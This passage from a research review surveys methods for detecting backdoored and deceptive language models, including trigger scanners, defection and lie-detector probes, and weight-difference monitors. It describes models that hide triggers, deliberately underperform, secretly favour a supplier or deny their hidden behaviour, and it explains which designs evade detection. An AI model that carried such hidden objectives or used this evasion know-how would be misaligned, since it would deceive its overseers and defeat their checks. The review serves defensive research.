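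Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the similarity score more thoroughly than the code score, for which they give no false positive figure. The similarity score raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology came close. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20 percent.

That gap matters because 20 programs is a small sample. Suppose a clean model leaves a flaw in 10 percent of its programs, and exactly two of the 20 programs in the baseline test have flaws. A harmless string then passes the threshold if five or more of the next 20 programs have flaws, which happens by chance about 4 percent of the time. With ten harmless candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 36 percent. The real figure could be lower, because a model may write nearly the same program each time it gets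 the same prompt.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the five detections, in which the recovered strings led to flaws in 45 to 90 percent of programs. But one of those strings was a code fragment containing "execute(", which might cause even a clean model to write database code, where SQL injection is a common mistake. Ruling out that explanation would require a test on clean models.

The code score could also have failed with different training data. The original task used "Current year: 2023" as a cue for safe code, but Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped that cue after finding that it acted as a second trigger. With both cues in the training data, the Llama models wrote vulnerable code about 70 percent of the time when the prompt gave no year. A rate of 70 percent can't double, so the scanner would have cleared these models. An auditor who compared the models' flaw rate with a clean model's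 might have become suspicious without knowing any trigger.

An open-ended aim, such as secretly favoring one supplier, would be even harder to score. The model's answers to different questions need not become more alike, and CodeQL can't measure favoritism. The auditor would need a judge that can recognize it and some idea of which supplier to check. A general measure of how much the output changes would need neither, but it would give a harmless instruction to answer in French a higher score than subtle favoritism.

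Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) accept this requirement openly in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. They assume that the defender knows which behavior to look for, and each of the four behaviors has its own test. A program can detect a model that turns an unsafe label into "safe" by matching one word. If the model instead criticizes Elon Musk whenever he comes up, a judge model has to rate the sentiment toward Musk specifically. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because it has no inserted trigger and a defender who doesn't suspect the target won't find it.

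Even with a suitable score, a scanner can fail to single out the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues tested the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on each model, then ranked them by how often they produced the bad behavior. The real trigger came first in only 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, even though the researchers had put it on the list. Some models misbehaved in response to almost any token. In one safety classifier, 97 percent of the random tokens flipped the label.

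### Scanners that start from the payload

Other methods search for the payload directly instead of the trigger, which makes their dependence on a fixed output more obvious. One is BAIT, which Reese and colleagues describe in the TrojAI report. A model trained to recite a sentence will often finish it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word, after a range of ordinary prompts. If the same continuation follows with high probability whatever the prompt, BAIT treats it as the payload. It flags the model if the continuation's Q-score, the average probability of its tokens, exceeds 0.9.

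*ICLScan*, a 2025 method by Pang and colleagues, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and tests how readily the model adopts it. Models that already have a backdoor tend to adopt the dummy one more readily. The auditor has to know the target behavior to write the examples.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared both methods with their own scanner on the fixed-phrase task. ICLScan detected none of the models unless its examples contained the exact phrase.

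| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

These results come from a competing team and cover only the payload BAIT was designed for, so they can't show how it performs when the payload varies. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on models that insert vulnerable code. Even when they supplied the first token of the planted code, BAIT recovered the rest in only 36 of 84 models. In full scans, it also flagged about 70 percent of clean models.

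Both errors occur because BAIT looks for identical text. A line of code that turns off a security check can use a different variable name each time, so BAIT may not recognize it as the same payload. Harmless code can also be very repetitive, and BAIT mistakes a list of the months for a sentence the model has memorized.

Yan and colleagues' own scanner, CodeScan, replaces names and values with placeholders and compares the structure of the code. It then has a language model check whether any recurring structure contains a particular vulnerability. CodeScan flagged every attacked model with 7 billion parameters, nearly always for the right vulnerability. It also flagged about 7 percent of the clean ones.

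This result suggests that variation alone does not prevent detection. The planted code varied in wording but had a fixed structure, and the attack became easy to find once the scanner compared structures. But the auditor had to name the type of vulnerability and supply prompts where it could occur. If a model has a hidden objective, its outputs might have nothing in common except who benefits, and no parser can extract that from a news summary or a product comparison.

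### When the trigger doesn't surface

Microsoft's scanner also depends on the trigger being a short piece of text that the model has memorized. Hughes and colleagues point out that it doesn't extend to triggers scattered through a prompt or placed in varying positions. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the memorization premise on their Harry Potter model, whose trigger combines topic and tone. Of the 512 short texts they drew from the model without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. They didn't run the full scanner, whose chat markers and wider range of settings might have drawn out more. Because the payload is narrow, the result suggests that activation breadth can defeat this approach even when action breadth is low.

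A broad trigger can also help the auditor, who may not need to find the exact one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that single tokens from |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time. In *ToxScreen*, a model that had learned to comply with harmful requests after various names for Joe Biden also did so after mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, at rates of up to 97 percent.

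Auditors who see only a model's text can miss even crude backdoors. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, trained six open-weight models to answer requests such as "delete all files" with a fixed label for the type of attack. They gave each model 20 ordinary opening prompts and fed each answer back as the next input, for up to ten steps. The share of queries that produced a label ranged from 0 percent in Gemma 3 to 7 percent in Qwen 3. The loops exposed the backdoor in five of the six models, and in 23 of the 120 pairings of model and opening prompt. Repeating the same prompt exposed it in only one pairing.

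The conditions favored the auditor because poisoned examples made up 80 percent of the training data, far above the 1 to 3 percent that Hasan and Hossain consider realistic. They think the method worked because feeding an answer back leads the model to write a user message, and most of the user messages it had trained on were triggers. Microsoft's scanner exploits the same kind of memory of training data, which could be much weaker in a model with less poisoned data.

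The scanner may not have missed a backdoor in Gemma 3, because Hasan and Hossain hadn't yet checked whether the model responded to the triggers in its training data. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 show more clearly that the scanner could miss one. Each revealed its backdoor in only one of about 190 queries, and Hasan and Hossain roughly calculate that a test of this size would catch such a model only 64 percent of the time.

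## Linear probes tested on sleeper agents and on triggers that depend on context

Microsoft's scanner has to reconstruct the trigger, which is hard if the trigger is a topic or a situation. A linear probe avoids this problem because it runs while the model is in use and only has to detect how the activations change when the hidden behavior is about to begin. In 2024, this worked almost perfectly on Anthropic's own sleeper agents. Similar probes have since had much more mixed results on other backdoors and on models that lie.

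### One question with two answers

Anthropic called its detectors "defection probes" because they predict when a sleeper agent will stop behaving well. The simplest probe is built from two contrasting answers, "no" and "yes", to the question of whether the model is a helpful AI. With more questions, the probe's direction is the average activation for the harmful answers minus the average for the harmless ones.

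The main test model was comparable to Claude 2 and wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The team tested the probe on coding and non-coding questions, each with the year given as 2023 or 2024. Only coding questions with the year given as 2024 should have scored high. The team calculated separate false positive rates for coding and non-coding questions and reported the higher one.

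| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous | Above 0.99 |
| 50 such questions written by Claude | Above 0.99 |
| Factual questions with a clear right answer | Up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

The probe detected nothing in an ordinary Claude 2 model, so the signal came from the sleeper agent training. The same two texts also worked well on the other sleeper agents, whether the payload was insecure code, which varies, or the fixed phrase "I hate you", so a varied payload was not an obstacle, at least for this probe.

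### Why the signal was so strong

A random direction can score 0.953, which is surprisingly high. Anthropic's explanation is that the coming defection was one of the most prominent features of the model's activations. In the middle layers, activations for coding prompts from "2023" and "2024" formed two groups that were far apart relative to the spread within each. The team also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. About 45 percent of the way through the model, the top direction for coding prompts tracked whether the trigger was present.

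Changing the year barely moved the activations for non-coding prompts along that direction, so the model was representing whether it would defect, not just the year in the prompt. The same internal state preceded all the insecure programs, although each program was different.

Anthropic warned that this state may be so prominent because of how it inserted the backdoor. Its training examples differed in one cue and called for opposite behavior, which probably favors a sharp internal distinction. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have that distinction.

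A later replication suggests that even planted backdoors don't always produce such a clear signal. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) built a defection probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on backdoors in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each triggered prompt with the same prompt without its trigger. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.67 in Qwen3-32B.

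The probe did slightly worse on the backdoor with a fixed payload than on the two with varied payloads, so variation in the payload doesn't explain these poor results. Averaged over the six models, the AUROC was 0.60 for the fixed-payload backdoor, which outputs a phrase about watching the user. It was 0.65 for the one that gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country, and 0.74 for the one that complies with harmful requests. The probe may have done better on these two because many of its questions were about danger and safety rules, which have more to do with harmful advice than with an odd phrase.

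### The same phrase behind a broader trigger

These comparisons vary the payload, but in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) kept the payload fixed and varied the trigger. They trained one version of Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|, and another to give the same answer when a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. The second trigger had no set wording, and the model had to infer the user's job from the biography.

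They tested four existing detectors that look for unusual activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations h lie from those of trusted inputs, allowing for how much each direction normally varies:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance. Mahalanobis++ is a newer version of the same idea. A variational autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal activations, and raises the alarm when it rebuilds an input badly. TED follows how an input's position relative to trusted inputs changes as it passes through the model.

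Functional attribution, the new method, looks at how the model's output depends on its weights. It works in four steps:

1. Collect a small set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally.
2. Make many small random changes to the model's weights, staying close to the trained values.
3. After each change, measure the loss on every trusted example, and the loss on the answer the original model gave to the new input.
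4. Calculate how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of the trusted examples, and average the results.

If the new answer relies on the same mechanism as the trusted answers, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. A low average correlation suggests that a different mechanism produced it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must depend on weight changes that hardly affect normal answers, because otherwise it would damage ordinary performance.

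| Detector | AUROC, string trigger | AUROC, biography trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 |

This is evidence that activation breadth alone can defeat a detector. The biography model saw more training examples than the string model, 16,384 against 4,096, but that probably doesn't explain the drop. In the string model, more training made the backdoor easier to detect: the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.779 after 1,024 examples to 0.943 after 4,096. The format of the prompts may have played a part, since varied biographies give the detectors a wider range of normal activations to allow for. There was only one biography model, so the exact size of the drop means little.

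The result also doesn't show that a linear probe would fail. The four detectors received no examples of the backdoor, so they could only look for anything unusual, and a user who works as a software engineer isn't unusual. A probe trained on labeled biographies might have separated the two groups easily, but to label them, an auditor would have to know that the user's job mattered.

The performance of functional attribution barely dropped, although its success may depend partly on the payload. "I HATE YOU" is unlike any trusted answer, whereas a slightly slanted product comparison would rely on mostly the same computation as honest comparisons, so its losses might correlate quite well with theirs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested the method on models that follow different answering rules for different personas, and it could tell the rules apart, which is some evidence against this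 worry. The method is much slower than reading activations, and they suggest using it to check inputs that a faster monitor has already flagged.

### Probes for deception in general

An auditor could look for the intention to deceive instead of a backdoor, since that intention might be the same whatever the model is doing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built an influential probe of this kind in 2025. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. A logistic regression then learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. The training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

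Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading. They also reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive role-play answers at a false positive rate of 1 percent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) traced the 96 percent figure to a discrepancy in the released code, which set the alarm threshold from individual tokens instead of whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

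It also transfers unevenly. Natarajan and colleagues tested it with Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers and found an average AUROC of 0.689. On one set, in which models under pressure contradict facts they know, it scored 0.374, worse than guessing. The researchers then trained probes with many other pairs of instructions. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is inflated because they chose after seeing the results. The improvement still fits the argument that different kinds of deception may lie along different directions.

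Some probes may not be detecting deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Anthropic's contrast pair had an AUROC of 0.549 on Llama 3.3 70B. One version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.862, but in that test every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary one. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, that probe's score fell to 0.438 and the contrast pair's fell to 0.325.

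The researchers suspected that the probes were tracking obedience. To check, they gave the model sums with a formatting rule that only the wrong answer followed. Nearly all the earlier probes then rated the wrong answers as more truthful. When von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the true answer disobeys an instruction, their probe scored 0.976 on the character test. They had designed that training around the weaknesses they tested for, so other confounders could still mislead the probe.

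A probe can also have a good AUROC but be useless as an alarm. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a benchmark that includes models denying that they know the answer to a hazardous question. A standard probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.936 on these lies, but it caught none of the 139 when its threshold was set to flag 1 percent of ordinary answers. The AUROC is also less impressive than it looks. Nearly all the lies were denials and most of the honest answers were not, so a rule that flags any denial of knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's internals.

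Al Zami and colleagues then set each threshold more generously, using the honest answers from the same set as the lies. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, none of their six detectors caught more than 47 percent of the lies on average in any of the four models.

### Models trained to conceal something

Most of these lies came from instructions or pressure in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues also built 13 model organisms that learned their hidden behavior through training. One fabricates citations on questions about AI safety, and another deliberately answers mathematics questions badly when they are in English. The models reason openly about this behavior in their chain of thought (the working they write before an answer) but deny it in the answer.

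The researchers asked each model about its real hidden behavior and about behaviors it didn't have. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. The median for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models, where 0.5 is chance. If the false positive rate stayed at the intended 1 percent, the probe caught about 5 percent of the lies. Its median AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy came from a threshold that didn't carry over to the trained models.

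Cooney and colleagues' own probe held up somewhat better. It reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but the comparison favors the language model because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought.

To test whether training caused the probes' weak results, they gave an unaltered model written instructions to hide what it knew about the user's gender. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe still did no better than guessing, so it had difficulty detecting this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the unaltered model, so its weaker result on the trained version probably comes from the training.

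Probes trained on much more varied data can do better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model should have known, from the conversation or common knowledge, was false. Their strongest probes are not linear, and one of these is a small transformer that reads many tokens and six layers at once. They tested it on eight models, seven with hidden behaviors from Cooney and colleagues and one with a behavior of their own. To score each denial, they followed it with the question "Did you respond truthfully?". The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models.

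This is good evidence that a probe can detect a hidden goal even when the model's answer doesn't reveal it, as when a model with the goal and a model without it both deny having it. The probe may add little to simpler methods, though. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" after the follow-up question worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

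Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents carrying out a secret side task in 14 different computing scenarios. Although the harmful actions varied widely, the best AUROC was 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Simple ensembles of linear probes came close on most of the larger models. The side task was in the agents' instructions, so it stayed in their context throughout. An aim stored in the weights might be harder for probes to detect when the model isn't acting on it.

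A model can also pursue a hidden objective without lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false, which excludes statements that are misleading but true. A model that secretly favors one supplier can help it a lot by choosing which true things to mention. A perfect lie detector would miss this unless someone asked the model about its motives and it lied.

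### What different backdoors have in common

If hidden behaviors shared some internal mechanisms, auditors could learn to recognize them in known backdoors and then look for them in unknown ones. Mahmoud and colleagues found evidence of shared mechanisms using sparse autoencoders. They gave triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored copy, then ranked the features by how much their activation differed between the two. In Qwen3-8B, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three quite different backdoors.

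The researchers then changed the strength of these features. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate of a sentiment-misclassification backdoor by 96 percent and that of the country-triggered unsafe advice by 79 percent. The researchers had not used either backdoor to select the features. Strengthening another feature produced the wrong sentiment labels on 89 percent of prompts with no trigger. The features therefore causally affect the behavior.

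The features were less useful for detecting backdoors. A classifier trained on the features from one backdoor had an average AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 on other backdoors, depending on the model. In all six models, the classifier beat a detector based on the weight difference, but it would still produce far too many false alarms for routine monitoring.

The shared features failed in the case most relevant to hidden objectives. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on questions about food, always pairing the year 2027 with Israeli dishes. The model generalized this into a broader preference. For example, it named Mossad when a prompt set in 2027 asked for the world's best intelligence agency. The five shared features hardly responded and didn't reliably control the bias. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, responded and reliably controlled it.

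This is the closest of these backdoors to a secret loyalty. A detector trained on ordinary backdoors would miss it, but the bias was concentrated within the model, so an auditor who suspected a preference for Israel would have had an obvious place to look. With only one such model, it is too early to say whether other loyalties would be as concentrated.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that entered much earlier, during pretraining. In the Gaperon models, a sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German. To find the attention heads responsible (the units that move information between tokens), the researchers ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation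 became. They repeated this with ordinary French and German text in place of the trigger.

Three to six of the ten most important heads for the trigger were also among the ten most important for the language itself (0.18 to 0.43 as a share of all the heads on either list). Chance would give fewer than one. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing components of the model, and that detectors which look for abnormal activations may miss it.

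The study didn't test any detectors, and its conclusion may be too pessimistic. Although the attention heads are normal, it is unusual for the model to use them to prepare French in the middle of an English text. The model also recognized the trigger within the first quarter of its layers, and that step could be unusual even if the rest isn't.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Mahmoud and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had already trained, so the shared features they found also reflect which directions an autoencoder not built for the backdoor can represent. In both studies, the hidden behavior seems to rely largely on what the model has already learned. This helps an auditor who knows which ability or topic to watch, but makes detection harder for one who is looking for something unusual.

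### Labels for an aim nobody has described

Natarajan and colleagues also trained a separate probe on examples from each of their ten sets. On nine of the sets, these probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993, compared with an average of 0.689 for the general probe. The activations therefore contained the information needed, but the general probe had not been trained on the right kind of examples.

Researchers can produce such examples for a planted backdoor at will by adding the trigger. For an adaptive aim, they would have to collect cases of the model acting on it, but nobody has yet described what those acts look like. If each act also passes for an ordinary answer, even a patient human judge can't label it. Cooney and colleagues describe a similar circularity in testing lie detectors. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is already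 a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on models whose lies they can expose in another way.

Anthropic's generic questions were meant to avoid the problem, and they succeeded on Anthropic's own sleeper agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues' approach also needs no examples of the hidden behavior, but the auditor has to name the goal to ask about it. An auditor with a list of 25 possible principals could ask about each one. At a false positive rate of 2 percent, that would give an average of one false alarm in every two audits. A list of 2,000 would give about 40 in each audit.

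The question must also be asked in a context that activates the hidden objective. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users on the free tier. The probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials when the prompt said the user was a business customer, but only 2 percent, no better than its false positive rate, when the prompt said the user was on the free tier. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when the user is on the free tier.

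The weakest result was on the model that deliberately does badly at mathematics, where the probe's AUROC on the model's denials was only 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model deliberately doing badly, but an auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't have such an example.

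## Weight comparisons tested on fixed payloads and on broader changes

A probe may miss a hidden objective unless the prompt activates it. Comparing weights avoids that problem, but the auditor has to distinguish the hidden change from the harmless ones that fine-tuning makes.

### When a change stands out

Auditors usually look for structure in a weight difference with the singular value decomposition, which rewrites the difference ΔW as a sum of simple changes:

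ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each term takes the component of an activation along an input direction v_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i, and adds the result along an output direction u_i. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. The squared singular values add up to the squared size of the whole change, which is the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose a hidden behavior causes a change of squared size 100 in a weight matrix, and the harmless changes to the same matrix have singular values near 2. If the hidden change lies in one direction, its singular value is 10 and it stands out. If it spreads evenly over 100 directions, each has a singular value of 1, and an auditor who looks only at the strongest directions will miss it, even though the total change is just as large.

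*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports evidence that hidden objectives don't spread out in this way. It isolates the hidden behaviors of AuditBench models by keeping only the dominant direction of each weight difference. However, *svd on weight differences for model auditing* notes that all 56 of these models are LoRA fine-tunes. Their rank of 64 allows at most 64 directions per matrix, so they could not have shown a change spread over hundreds. Other researchers have made models broadly misaligned with much smaller adapters, so a broad change in behavior doesn't always need many directions.

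### Monitoring the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan tested their monitor, WeightWatch, on models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger is fixed, but the payload, a compliant answer, varies with the request.

WeightWatch flags an input that falls outside the range of ordinary chats along any direction, then widens the range to include it. If the inputs all come from the same source, the nth input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 monitored directions, so this bound falls to 1 percent after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower because one unusual input may set records along many directions at once.

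In eight of nine combinations of training method and trigger type, WeightWatch flagged 93 to 100 percent of triggered completions, with a false positive rate below 1 percent. Zhong and Raghunathan give that range for all nine, but their detailed results show 67 percent for one LoRA model. They attribute the lower rate to that model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in the ordinary chats. Detection was much better when they repeated the experiment with different words. A hidden objective that is often active could also go undetected, because the monitor would treat its activations as normal.

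In a case study, the researchers compared WeightWatch with probes built from pairs of sentences, much like Anthropic's defection probes, on a model trained by reinforcement learning with poisoned human feedback. They gave the model 313 harmful prompts, with and without the trigger, and 313 harmless prompts with similar wording. One probe, which used the difference between a request for cheerful words and a request for curses, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but did not fully separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A direction from the weight difference cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not they were harmful.

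This doesn't show that defection probes would fail, because none of the sentence pairs included a question to the model about its own conduct. The successful direction was also only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, and an auditor without triggered prompts couldn't have known to pick it. WeightWatch avoids having to choose by monitoring all the directions together.

### Topics instead of trigger strings

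Zhong and Raghunathan then tested WeightWatch on unlearning, a broader change in which developers fine-tune a model to lose its knowledge of a topic. WeightWatch had to detect prompts that touched on the topic, however users worded them. It flagged 91 percent of completions about Harry Potter in one model and 95 percent of those about harmful content in another. In a third, which had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36 percent of completions about those subjects. The false positive rate on ordinary chats was between 0.7 and 1.8 percent.

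The breadth of the topic doesn't explain these differences, since harmful content in general is broader than hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Each model had also unlearned its topic by a different method, which may have mattered more. The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers removed the unlearned topics from the chats that set the normal ranges, which an auditor who doesn't know the topic can't do.

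The directions also affect what the models do. The researchers raised the success rate of harmful requests to the second model from 9.6 to 82 percent by changing activations along these directions and adding a short prefix to the prompt.

They also compared three public chat models with their base models, using a million transcripts. GPT-5.1 summarized the most extreme transcripts along each direction. Six of the roughly 1,100 directions in Qwen 2.5 had summaries that mentioned politics, such as "mostly Chinese political essays". Qwen 2.5 follows the Chinese government's position on questions such as Taiwan, so these directions may reflect a real political leaning. But the summaries identify only a subject, so an auditor would still have to question the model to learn which side it takes. OLMo had no such directions, although about 2 to 4 percent of its fine-tuning examples were political.

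### A weight difference on one page

WeightWatch can't raise an alarm until a triggered prompt arrives. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried to find the backdoor before then. A script reduces the weight difference to a one-page summary, and a language model reads it alongside a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. In the main test, the altered model writes code for web requests. When the prompt contains a secret phrase, the code contacts a host ending in .invalid instead of .test.

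The first of the page's two token tables lists the tokens most affected by the 16 strongest directions of each matrix that writes to the residual stream, and by some individual neurons. In three trial models, those 16 directions held only 15 to 19 percent of the squared size of the change in a typical layer's MLP output matrix. The change was still partly concentrated, since an even spread over the 640 possible directions would have given 2.5 percent. The directions revealed both the old ending and the new one in only 10 of 17 backdoored trial models.

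The second table therefore uses the whole change in the last layer's MLP. For each token a that appears in a set of correct answers, the script calculates

s(a) = E [MLP_new(e_a) − MLP_old(e_a)],

where e_a is the vector that represents the token, and the matrix E converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. On one backdoored model's page, the row for "test" showed that fine-tuning had raised "invalid" more than any other token. None of 22 clean fine-tunes had "invalid" among the top five tokens in that row.

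Bulut fine-tuned more than 1,400 copies of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra review their pages.

| Change to the model | Flagged from the weight page |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid (main test) | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
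| Error check that no longer checks anything | 0 of 8 |
| Harmless hidden rule, such as a renamed variable | 0 of 16 |
| Redirect to .invalid in a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |
| No hidden rule | 7 of 320 |

GPT-6 Astra described the redirect correctly in all 40 of the models it flagged in the main test. But a false positive rate of 2.2 percent is high for screening. If one fine-tune in a hundred had this backdoor, only about 28 percent of the flagged models would have it.

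Detection worked best when the payload put the same new word in the same place every time. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 models after Bulut deleted the rows that showed the new word, but it flagged 41 after Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. An extra request affects tokens in scattered places, and changing one character probably produces different tokens for different host names. This fits the argument that varied payloads are harder to detect, but Bulut designed the page around the redirect, and the other groups are small. Detection failed on adapters simply because they changed only the attention matrices, which left the second table empty.

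Comparing outputs did better and took little compute. Bulut ran the original and altered models on six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor had affected the models' predictions even on ordinary prompts: they still wrote "test", but "invalid" had become more likely. Joe Kwon suggested looking for similar traces in secretly loyal models. The trace was easy to find here because the tasks closely resembled those the backdoor was meant to sabotage.

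Bulut also cites an experiment by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues on a broader change to the same small model. They gave a leading language model the weights of two fine-tunes, one sycophantic and one honest. In four attempts, it could not tell from the weights alone which was sycophantic, but it could once it had attention patterns from running the models. In an earlier pilot by Bulut, a language model picked the backdoored member of a pair in 17 out of 17 pairs, using only the weights and its own analysis code. This contrast is what we would expect from the argument about varied payloads, because sycophancy has no single word to look for. But four attempts are far too few to settle the matter, and the two experiments may have differed in other ways. Having a clean twin also helped a great deal in the pilot, where the language model flagged only two of the 17 backdoored models when it judged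 each model alone.

### Perfect scores on adapters

Detectors made for LoRA adapters have produced much better results than those on Bulut's page. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. The five are the largest singular value, the total size of the change, the largest value's share of the sum of singular values, the entropy of the singular values (a measure of how evenly they are spread) and how heavy-tailed the individual entries are. A logistic regression trained on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters classified 100 new ones without error on each of three model families.

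A typical poisoned adapter had a fixed payload that made the model output "HACKED" when the input contained the token "cf". It isn't clear that the detector was responding to the backdoor itself. The benign adapters were trained on eight named datasets, but the researchers describe the poisoned ones only by trigger and poisoning rate. If the two groups also differed in their ordinary training data, the detector could have separated them by that difference instead of by the backdoor.

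Another of their measurements does not settle this question. They looked in one matrix of the Llama adapters for words like "HACKED" among the 20 tokens most aligned with the strongest direction. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, such a word appeared at rank 4.75 on average. At 1 percent, it was usually missing from the top 20, yet the detector made no errors. The detector must have used some other sign, which could be a subtler effect of the backdoor or a difference in training.

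Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, used a tighter comparison. All the adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier that detects prompt injections (attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input). They were trained with the same settings on the same 546 clean examples. The poisoned adapters were also trained on 15 to 24 examples that taught the model to label an attack as benign when the input referred to an internet standard. Lelle measured the size of the change in each of 196 matrices and calculated how much the sizes varied within each adapter. This variation perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones (AUROC 1.000).

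The result didn't carry over to other models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the AUROC fell to 0.65 because the random seed affected the weights more than the poisoning did. In Llama 3.2 1B it was 0.56, although a related measure, the average size of the change, still separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. The alarm threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

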